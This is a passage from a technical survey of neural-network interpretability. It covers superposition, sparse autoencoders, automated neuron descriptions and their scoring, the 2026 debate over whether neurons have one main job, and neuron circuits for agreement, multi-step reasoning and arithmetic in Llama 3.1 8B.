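∂m/∂xⱼ = the sum over i of uⱼᵢ × ∂m/∂hᵢ

Changing one neuron has the opposite problem, because it alters the reading of every feature whose direction has a nonzero coordinate on that neuron. If later layers depend on the readings r₁, r₂ and so on, then

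∂m/∂hᵢ = the sum over j of uⱼᵢ × ∂m/∂rⱼ

Suppose the two dimensions of the pentagon are two neurons, and u₁ points along the first. Raising the first neuron by 0.1 changes the five readings by 0.10, 0.03, −0.08, −0.08 and 0.03. Suppose also that feature 2 counts towards an answer and feature 5 counts against it, so that m = r₂ − r₅. Raising the first neuron raises r₂ and r₅ equally, so the derivative of m with respect to it is zero. The derivative with respect to the second neuron is about 1.90. On an input that contains only feature 2, the two neurons' activations are 0.31 and 0.95, and their scores are 0 and 1.81.

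These scores are correct, since removing the first neuron would not change m. But its score of zero is the sum of its effects on two different features, and in general neither neuron's score measures the effect of feature 2 alone. With another input or metric, the same neuron might have a large score because of a different feature.

Spreading a feature over many neurons also lowers each neuron's score. If a feature's direction has equal coordinates on 100 neurons and the metric responds only to that feature, each neuron receives 1% of the total. A ranking could then place a neuron with a small effect of its own above all 100, although their combined effect is far larger. Under superposition, the derivative still predicts the effect of a small change to the neuron, but it no longer corresponds directly to any one feature.

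### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would other mechanisms, and these mechanisms have different consequences for explaining a network's decisions.

- **Rotation.** Two features can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although there are enough neurons and the features do not interfere.
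- **Accidents of training.** Victor Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can lead several features to settle on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there.
- **Redundancy.** Noise during training can make it useful to spread a feature over several neurons, so that losing one of them does less harm.

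A better set of axes would separate the features completely if rotation is the cause, but no set of axes can do so under superposition, because there are more features than axes. For this reason, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features, not by neurons' responses. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features' values accurately. A list of polysemantic neurons does not establish either condition.

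Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the texts that most activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron. A list of a neuron's apparent meanings is therefore weak evidence for any of these mechanisms. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers have not measured how much each mechanism contributes to polysemantic neurons in trained models.

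### Theorems, toy models and hypotheses

The theory combines mathematical results with experiments on tiny networks and conjectures about large ones.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If features outnumber neurons, some features have no neuron of their own | Theorem |
| A space with n axes has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions | Theorem |
| A decoder can recover sparse features from fewer numbers than there are features | Theorem, for suitable directions and decoders |
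| Training leads to superposition when features are sparse enough | Result in toy models |
| A network can compute with features in superposition | Shown in toy models, and by mathematical constructions for some tasks |
| A large language model's features are directions and outnumber its neurons | Hypothesis |
| Superposition is the main cause of its polysemantic neurons | Hypothesis |

High-dimensional geometry makes the hypotheses plausible. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. In a space with that many dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.008, so any two features would interfere very little. Interference accumulates when many features are active. For example, 100 active features of strength 1 in random directions typically disturb the reading of another feature by about 0.08.

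The theorems on recovering features are harder to apply to transformers. When k of d features are active, methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activity need a width proportional to k × log(d/k), while a single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly as k². A transformer's next layer applies a linear map and a nonlinearity, and neither result shows what that layer can recover. The guarantee for sparse search also requires conditions on the feature directions that nobody can check without knowing those directions.

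*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) applies the pigeonhole principle to show that neurons must be polysemantic when features far outnumber them. This follows with certainty, but that a model has so many features is an assumption. The assumption is reasonable because language contains an enormous number of people, places and topics, though no one has independently counted the features a model uses.

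Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their small networks to real ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) lists superposition among its assumptions and mentions a partial counterargument from neuroscience. Cells that respond to faces, for example, are strikingly similar across individuals and species, which suggests that some prominent features have dedicated neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and others argued in 2026 that researchers had misread the evidence for it.

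### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, an attribution method needs to know which ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them from a large sample of a layer's activations. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, and it computes their activations z from the layer's activity h. It then rebuilds that activity from a learned dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

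z = ReLU(Eh + b)

rebuilt h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

In the basic version, training adjusts the weights E, the directions and the constants to minimise

squared rebuilding error + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The penalty, with strength λ, pushes most activations to zero on any one input. The few that remain active are the learned features. A researcher can score each one by multiplying its activation zⱼ by the derivative of the metric along dⱼ. If the dictionary contained the five directions of the pentagon, the entire score of 1.81 in the earlier example would go to feature 2.

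A real dictionary rebuilds the activity imperfectly. Let s be the list of the metric's derivatives with respect to the neurons, and e the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The total of activation times derivative over the neurons then divides into

h · s = the sum over j of zⱼ × (dⱼ · s) + c · s + e · s

The last term, which belongs to no learned feature, can be large even if e is small, because the metric may be very sensitive to what is missing. In a 2025 study described by Shi and colleagues, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with related dictionaries containing 10 million features. Weighted by strength, 39% of the influence on the paths from input to output still passed through error terms. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in measurements by Leo Gao and colleagues it appeared to approach a constant above zero,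 for reasons that remain unclear.

The training objective can also produce the wrong features. In feature splitting, several learned features together represent one underlying feature. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues tested this with artificial data that had exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 directions achieved a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. Finding many specialised features in a language model therefore does not prove that the model distinguishes them. Splitting also divides the attribution score, so a very important feature can appear as many features with low scores.

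In feature absorption, a learned feature is inactive on some inputs where it should be active. Suppose a layer represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as separate directions, each with strength 1. An accurate autoencoder would activate both features on "short", for a penalty of 2. It can reconstruct the same activity for a penalty of 1 by leaving the S feature inactive and adding its direction to the feature for "short". David Chanin and colleagues proved that this change lowers the penalty without affecting the reconstruction error, and found an example in Gemma 2 2B. A learned feature for words that begin with S did not respond to "short", while another feature, specific to that word, carried the spelling information. Removing the specific feature lowered the correct letter's score relative to other letters by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less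 than 0.5. Activation times derivative would give the S feature a score of zero on "short" because the feature is inactive there, even though the model was using the information that the word begins with S.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 directions, but by combining about four at a time it could account for 55% of the variance in the original set. Many learned features therefore appear to be combinations of others. Attribution to learned features, like attribution to neurons, depends on the choice of coordinates, because two dictionaries for the same layer can divide the same total differently.

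Random directions pose a problem for tests of autoencoders, as they did for the test by Szegedy and colleagues. Anton Korznikov and colleagues constrained an autoencoder's directions to stay close to their random starting values, and it still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. High scores on these evaluations therefore cannot establish that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

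Neurons avoid several of these problems. They are already part of the model, using them introduces no reconstruction error, and everyone who studies the same model has the same list of them. Learned features may still be worth the extra work if they explain a decision with fewer units, but Arora and colleagues dispute that they do. Directions may not be the right units either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that, because of the network's nonlinearities, strengthening the activity along a direction in one layer can change the direction of the activity in later layers, and therefore which features that later activity represents.

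## Whether single neurons can be described in words

A list of the neurons that most influenced a decision explains little until someone can say what each one does, because a label like "neuron 2760 in layer 28" gives only a neuron's location. A language model has too many neurons for people to examine one by one, so researchers use other language models to write the descriptions. Researchers disagree about how accurate these descriptions are and how many neurons do something simple enough to describe.

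### Writing and scoring a description

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote and tested the descriptions in a procedure that many later studies have adapted:

1. Collect texts that strongly activate the neuron, show them to GPT-4 with the activation at every token, and ask for a short explanation.
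2. Give GPT-4 the explanation without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token of a set of texts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the explanation's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activity, and 0 means that they are no help. The square of the score is the share of the variation in activity that the predictions account for. An invented neuron that responds mainly to "Canada" shows how this works on one sentence:

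| | Winters | in | Canada | and | Norway | are | long | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "Canada" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "names of countries" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

The second description is much too broad, but it still scores 0.82 because the sentence names only one other country. A description this broad scores low only if the test texts include many near misses.

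Bills and colleagues calculated their main score on a mix of strongly activating and random texts. For 5,203 neurons (1.7%), the explanation scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half the variation in the neuron's activity. On random texts alone, where most neurons are inactive or only weakly active, the number fell to 732. A low score could mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find the meaning or to predict the neuron's activity well from a correct explanation.

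Later work improved the explanations. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce generated explanations for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It trained one model to write explanations and another to predict activations from them. The first model wrote several candidates, and Transluce kept the one that led to the best predictions.

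A score that takes less compute replaces the token-by-token predictions with a sorting task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies it to a model trained to use only a few neurons at a time. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons from its top-activating contexts, then used the description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. It sorted 86.6% of the texts correctly, 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The ordinary model's neurons therefore scored about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

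### Meanings that depend on the texts

All these methods start from a collection of texts, and the choice of collection can determine the description. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed this in 2021 by collecting the sentences from several datasets that most activated a neuron or a direction in BERT. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron could have a different theme in another dataset. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion.

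For example, if a neuron responds to reports of a loss, the texts that activate it most strongly would be about defeats in football reports and about falling share prices in financial news. Researchers with only one of these collections would confidently give the neuron too narrow a label. Researchers with both might conclude that it has two unrelated meanings, or might notice that both involve loss.

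*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) counts this dependence on the texts among the reasons the field gave up on reading neurons directly, since results did not carry over from one study to the next. It proposes treating a description as a measurement of a declared set of stimuli, with a stated unit and resolution. Other researchers can then repeat the measurement on different stimuli or on another version of the model and compare the results. The description still depends on the texts, but that dependence is made explicit.

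Jing Huang and colleagues proposed two stricter tests in 2023. The first is observational and checks whether the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to the concept named in the explanation, and on no others. The second is causal and uses activation patching. If a neuron supposedly represents which year a text mentions, transferring its activation from a text about 1990 to one about 1980 should make the model continue as though the year were 1990.

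Huang and colleagues applied both tests to OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-scoring explanations had many errors in the first test, and the neurons had little or no effect in the second. The causal test is hard for a single neuron to pass, because other neurons may carry the same information. Still, a high score for predicting strong activations evidently did not establish that an explanation accurately described when a neuron activates, or that the neuron affected how the network used the concept described.

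### Experiments with human subjects

Researchers can test whether a neuron makes sense to people by asking them. In three online experiments with 481 participants, Colin and colleagues compared neurons in the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16 with features that methods such as sparse autoencoders had learned from the same networks. They counted a neuron or feature as interpretable if participants could recognise a common visual pattern in the images that most activated it and then find that pattern in new images. In the first version of their paper, in 2024, they reported that learned features were easier to interpret than neurons, and that the advantage was greatest in the deepest layers.

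*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet. It uses principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most, instead of learned features. The most important components were easier for people to interpret than the most important neurons and explained more of what the network does.

The result was the same for a small one-layer language model. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate neurons and learned features on a scale from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median learned feature scored 12.

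These studies favour learned features or other directions over neurons, but they all used old or very small networks, and other networks might give a different result. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such a change by measuring how well people could predict which images would activate units in nine vision models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), a Google network from 2014, and larger models were no easier to interpret than smaller ones.

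### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is also from InceptionV1. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues showed that this neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which the network seemed to spread a car feature from one layer across several dog-detecting neurons in the next. The neuron and the circuit became standard examples of polysemanticity and superposition.

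In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, now at the American company Goodfire, withdrew both interpretations. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Of the circuit, he says that no later neuron uses the supposed combination of dog neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

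The new description of the neuron predicts its response to other objects. Several news reports list examples from the essay:

- The neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.
- It responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.
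- It responds to the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

The old description would not have predicted responses to flames, pool tables and trains, which are neither cats nor cars, so these responses support the new one. However, a person who looks for something that two groups of images have in common will nearly always find it, and a list of successful examples does not show how often the description fails. A stronger test would use plain drawings of Vs at many angles and cats whose faces do not form a V. If the drawings activated the neuron weakly and round-faced cats activated it strongly, "V shape" would name a collection of objects rather than describe what the neuron computes. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still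 detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a particular pose across cars, dogs and other objects, according to excerpts on the blog thezvi. He recommends trying to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer made sense to him. He attributes this to flaws in the architecture, because he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer after changes designed to help deep layers learn, with the same network size and training data. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had many neurons for particular kinds of car.

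This last observation bears on superposition. If networks packed unrelated features together when they ran out of neurons, smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures, but Cammarata found broader categories instead. If newer architectures are generally easier to interpret, his results are hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann and colleagues. Both could be right if only certain changes help, since his modified network was not one of the nine networks. Zimmermann's participants also had to predict activations from example images, while Cammarata judged the neurons himself after long study.

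### "One main job"

Cammarata's claim about language models attracted more attention. He estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

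He explains most of the remaining apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect patterns related to its first one during training, and then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of encoded characters and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found that they also involved "pr" words.

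Superposition and recursive generalisation both predict neurons that respond to several things. Under superposition, a neuron would group features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Recursive generalisation would instead group features that the network treats as related, and someone following training could see one develop from another. Cammarata says the second pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He argues that the reason things share a neuron matters much more than whether they count as one thing or two.

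The percentage depends heavily on how one counts, as he acknowledges in a footnote. One choice is how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is active on 1,000 texts, at a strength of about 9 on 100 texts about the *Titanic* and about 3 on 900 texts about other voyages or steam engines. An auditor who counts only activations above half the maximum will see only the texts about the *Titanic*. An auditor who takes the strongest 20% of the active texts will see 100 about the *Titanic* and 100 about other things. The 900 other texts also account for three times as much total activation as the *Titanic* texts.

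The other choice is what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "iy" neuron illustrates the disagreement. Its history shows why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", so the combination is not arbitrary. But someone who finds the neuron active in a particular decision, and has only the label "iy", may misread what it is responding to. To prevent this, the label would need to include the offshoots, and the neuron would then have several meanings in the ordinary sense.

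Cammarata argues for treating such a neuron as a single neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network evidently treats those meanings as similar. He regards the 90% figure as a rough indication and says he included it partly because early readers felt lost without a number. In the smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

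Many reports compared the 90% with the 1.7% of 2023. The two figures answer different questions:

| | 2023 | 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audits |
| What counted | Explanation predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

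A neuron with a single clear meaning fails the 2023 test if GPT-4 describes it badly, while one with two unrelated meanings can pass if the explanation mentions both. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same general point on his blog, that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like.

The 70% that Hindustan Times reports is for the same model as the 1.7%, and that model did not change between 2023 and 2026. Sampling 500 neurons adds an uncertainty of only about four percentage points either way. The whole difference must therefore come from better tools and a different standard, but it is impossible to tell from the two figures alone how much is due to each. A comparison would require scoring new explanations by the old method, or having people who don't know the hypothesis judge both sets.

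Comparing 70% with 90% is also difficult because the units differ. GPT-2's nonlinearity never goes much below zero, so its neurons effectively have one pole, while a gated neuron can have two. If 90% of poles had one job, independently of each other, then each pole would have one job in 81% of two-pole neurons, and many of those neurons would have a different job at each pole.

To control for people's tendency to find connections, an auditor could judge real neurons mixed with artificial ones, each made by combining the top texts of two unrelated neurons. The 90% figure for real neurons would be impressive if the auditor found "one main job" in 5% of the artificial ones, but would mean much less if the auditor found one in 60% of them.

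Nanda also worries, in Hindustan Times's paraphrase, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have the full picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. Many poles also remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so 3.3 million poles, and the unexplained 2% to 4% amounts to between about 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Cammarata expects this number to shrink as more neurons are explained, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it, as in a crossword. This could help with neurons that nobody understands yet, but it is less clear that it would reveal what a well-understood neuron does in an unusual combination.

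### Predicting a neuron from its description

On 10 November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its feed-forward blocks into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's top texts by mechanism rather than by whether they look alike. They traced which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Texts that look unrelated to a reader can belong to one mode if the network handles them in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers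 also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more moderate position than their essay's title suggests.

In one study, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which were then tested in several ways. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random texts with 95% accuracy. This is far better than GPT-4's results in 2023, but random texts are easy to reject. If a neuron fires only on passages about Colorado, the overly broad description "American states" would still distinguish them from most random passages. High accuracy on an artificial mixture of passages also doesn't guarantee reliability in ordinary use. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, then among 10,000 passages it will correctly flag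 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its positive predictions will be right.

Their second test is harder to pass with a vague description. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied activations that a model had predicted for each token from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The test covers only strong activations and measures how useful the description is to the rest of the network, so errors on tokens where the neuron has no influence count for little. In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions apply beyond the examples they came from.

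Looking only at strong activations is reasonable if the weak ones have little effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues tested this by keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations among the chosen experts on each token and setting the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The result is also relevant to the *Titanic* example, because it suggests that a neuron's weaker uses often contribute little to the output even when they are numerous.

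*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) challenged how far this result generalises. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Among the smaller relatives of Qwen3-32B, the number rose about sixfold from the smallest model tested to the largest.

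The group also argues that the figure for Goodfire's model is too low. One expert in that model is active on every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. When the group included this expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed unusually selective partly because the router sent each expert only certain kinds of tokens. The group had not checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

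The individual descriptions may still be correct, and the group has promised to test the 90% estimate separately. But there are a great many descriptions to read, and some neurons may have none. If 3% of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model were not understood, nearly 8,600 of the neurons contributing to each token would have no description.

### Activating inputs and effects on the output

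A correct description of what activates a neuron can still leave out its effect. If uₜ is the vector with which the model scores token t at the end, a neuron with activation h and output vector v makes this direct contribution to the token's score, apart from the final normalisation:

h × (v · uₜ)

The context changes h, but v · uₜ is fixed. So if two unrelated kinds of text activate a neuron with the same sign, the neuron directly promotes and suppresses the same words in both, though later layers may use its output differently.

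*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper, and the neuron raises the score of "John" on both prompts. Someone comparing only the prompts would call the neuron polysemantic, even though its effect on the output is the same. Transluce's description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". Cammarata describes a similar mistake with his *Titanic* neuron, using a tool that analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat".

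A description of a neuron also has to account for the sign of its activation. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. Reading the vector without checking the sign would suggest that the neuron suppresses "John".

Shone and Dunlap sampled many cases and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer. This is encouraging for explanations of single decisions, but it does not measure how many neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron that contributed one concept on some texts and an unrelated one on others, for instance through its two poles, would not count. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a description of a neuron's output applies beyond the neuron's own layer.

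Researchers can read an output vector without running any text, by calculating v · uₜ for every token in the vocabulary and looking at the highest values. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, found a statistical sign that such a list will make sense. Neurons with one coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of values is dominated by a few extreme ones:

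kurtosis = the average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here x is a token's value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If ten tokens out of 10,000 had a value of 1 and the others 0, the kurtosis would be about 1,000. Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to separate a neuron's weights into directions with clearer meanings. Because the method needs no texts, the choice of dataset cannot bias it, but you can't tell from the weights alone how often a neuron is active or in what contexts.

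In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on the texts that activate a unit with descriptions based on its effect on the network's output. The first kind better predicted what would activate the unit, and the second better predicted what would happen when they artificially activated it. Combining the two worked best overall, as one would expect if they describe separate properties, like selectivity and sensitivity.

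ADAG, a system published in 2026 for automatically describing the units in a circuit, builds both properties into its descriptions. It uses derivatives to calculate how much each input token contributed to a unit's activation, and how much the unit contributed to the score of each possible output token. A language model describes both lists in words, and another model scores the description by predicting the contributions from it. For the "John" neuron, the input part would differ between the password prompt and the Gospel prompt, while the output part would be "John" in both.

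Such a description is closer to an explanation of a particular answer than a list of activating texts is, because an input token counts only if it affected the neuron. But it has the weaknesses of the derivatives it relies on. If the score of "John" is saturated, the output part of the neuron's description may be blank.

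## Explaining a decision by a group of neurons

A language model's answer usually depends on many neurons, and a separate description of each one does not show how much of the answer they account for together. Researchers therefore use attribution scores to pick a set of neurons and then test the whole set. They call such a set, with the connections between its members, a circuit. Two measures compare a circuit with the intact network. Faithfulness, which the benchmark for attribution methods also uses, is the share of the metric that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Completeness applies the same scale to ablating the circuit itself. If m₀ is the metric when every neuron is at its average activation, then

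completeness = (m with the circuit itself ablated − m₀) / (m of the intact network − m₀)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 in the intact network and m₀ is 1. If m is 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the circuit removed, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

The second measure, completeness, detects backup neurons missing from the circuit. For example, either of the invented neurons A and B can produce the output without the other. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, but removing A doesn't change the output, because B still produces it. Completeness is therefore 1, which shows that something is missing from the circuit.

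### Subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used four sentence patterns from an existing benchmark. The simplest has one noun, as in "The parents", and the others add a second noun that may mislead the model, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they kept the highest-scoring neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and set the rest to their averages. When they scored neurons by relevance patching, keeping about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

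A neuron counts once for each token position where it belongs to the circuit, so a circuit of 200 may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. In a larger circuit of 500 for "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 of layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The top neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers, and several respond to singular or plural nouns. At "cars", the last word before the verb, most are in late layers and relate to the form of the verb. This order is consistent with the model detecting that the subject is plural, carrying that information past the second noun and then using it to choose "have" over "has".

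Earlier studies had concluded that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues point out that those studies used the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output as their "neurons". When they used the activations inside the block instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They attribute the difference to the activations inside the block having a privileged basis, which the block's output lacks. One active neuron adds a vector with thousands of coordinates to the residual stream, so keeping its effect could mean keeping a large share of those coordinates. The scores inside the block also had a wider spread, with more extreme values, so fewer units accounted for the same total.

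With integrated gradients as the score, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits. With relevance patching, they were about the same size. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with learned features. These results undercut the argument that autoencoders are needed to get small circuits, at least for this task. However, the comparison used ready-made autoencoders, and better ones might give smaller circuits. It also measured only the number of units, not how easy each one is to understand.

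The 200 neurons explain only part of how the model completes a sentence. The test leaves out whatever all the sentences have in common, such as the expectation of a verb, and it keeps the attention blocks running. A list of neurons also does not show how they interact. When Arora and colleagues selected connections between neurons instead, they needed around 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness, far more than anyone could read.

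### From Dallas to Austin

The same researchers then tried to follow a chain of reasoning in the version of the model trained for conversation. They asked it "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" (the answer is Austin). Their metric was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. After they excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit regardless of task, 257 remained. They read the automatically generated descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six clusters, which match the steps that Jack Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 in a different model, using learned features.

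| Cluster | Neurons | Layers | Did driving it change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The researchers tested each cluster by multiplying the activations of its neurons by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the cluster's two neurons help to identify the state, because general damage to the model would probably not leave it answering with capitals. The "say a capital" cluster includes the layer 23 neuron that the researchers also drove on its own.

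Much of this explanation depends on human choices, though. The researchers left out 234 of the 257 high-scoring neurons and chose the factor for each cluster separately. They knew which categories the earlier study had found, so they may have been more likely to notice neurons that fit those categories. They do not report driving random groups of neurons of the same size for comparison. The results support the claim that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step, but they do not show that the 23 neurons are the main reason for its answer.

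Another experiment by Arora and colleagues shows how selecting neurons by their descriptions can fail. They gave the model 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. Their measure was the same as choice probability, here the chance that a neuron scores higher on a random sum with a given last digit than on a random sum without it. For sums ending in 1, neuron 10677 in layer 21 reached 0.999. Its automatic description mentions only the word "and" before lists, so anyone choosing arithmetic neurons by description would have left it out.

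### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of addition. It found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" by adding ordinary numbers rather than by moving around a twelve-month circle. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February in later layers.

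They located the calculation with a method that learns a small set of directions in the residual stream. Copying the activity along these directions from one prompt to another should change the answer as though a single quantity, such as the month, had been swapped. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after that block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points and they could swap the result of the addition instead, so the block had evidently combined the two numbers.

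Transplants between tasks then showed that the result is an ordinary sum, which the model later converts to a month. Copying the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying activity from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to make it answer 14. When the model had given the wrong month, the transplant still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of its mistakes must arise in the conversion.

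The model represents a sum n by pairs of numbers:

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

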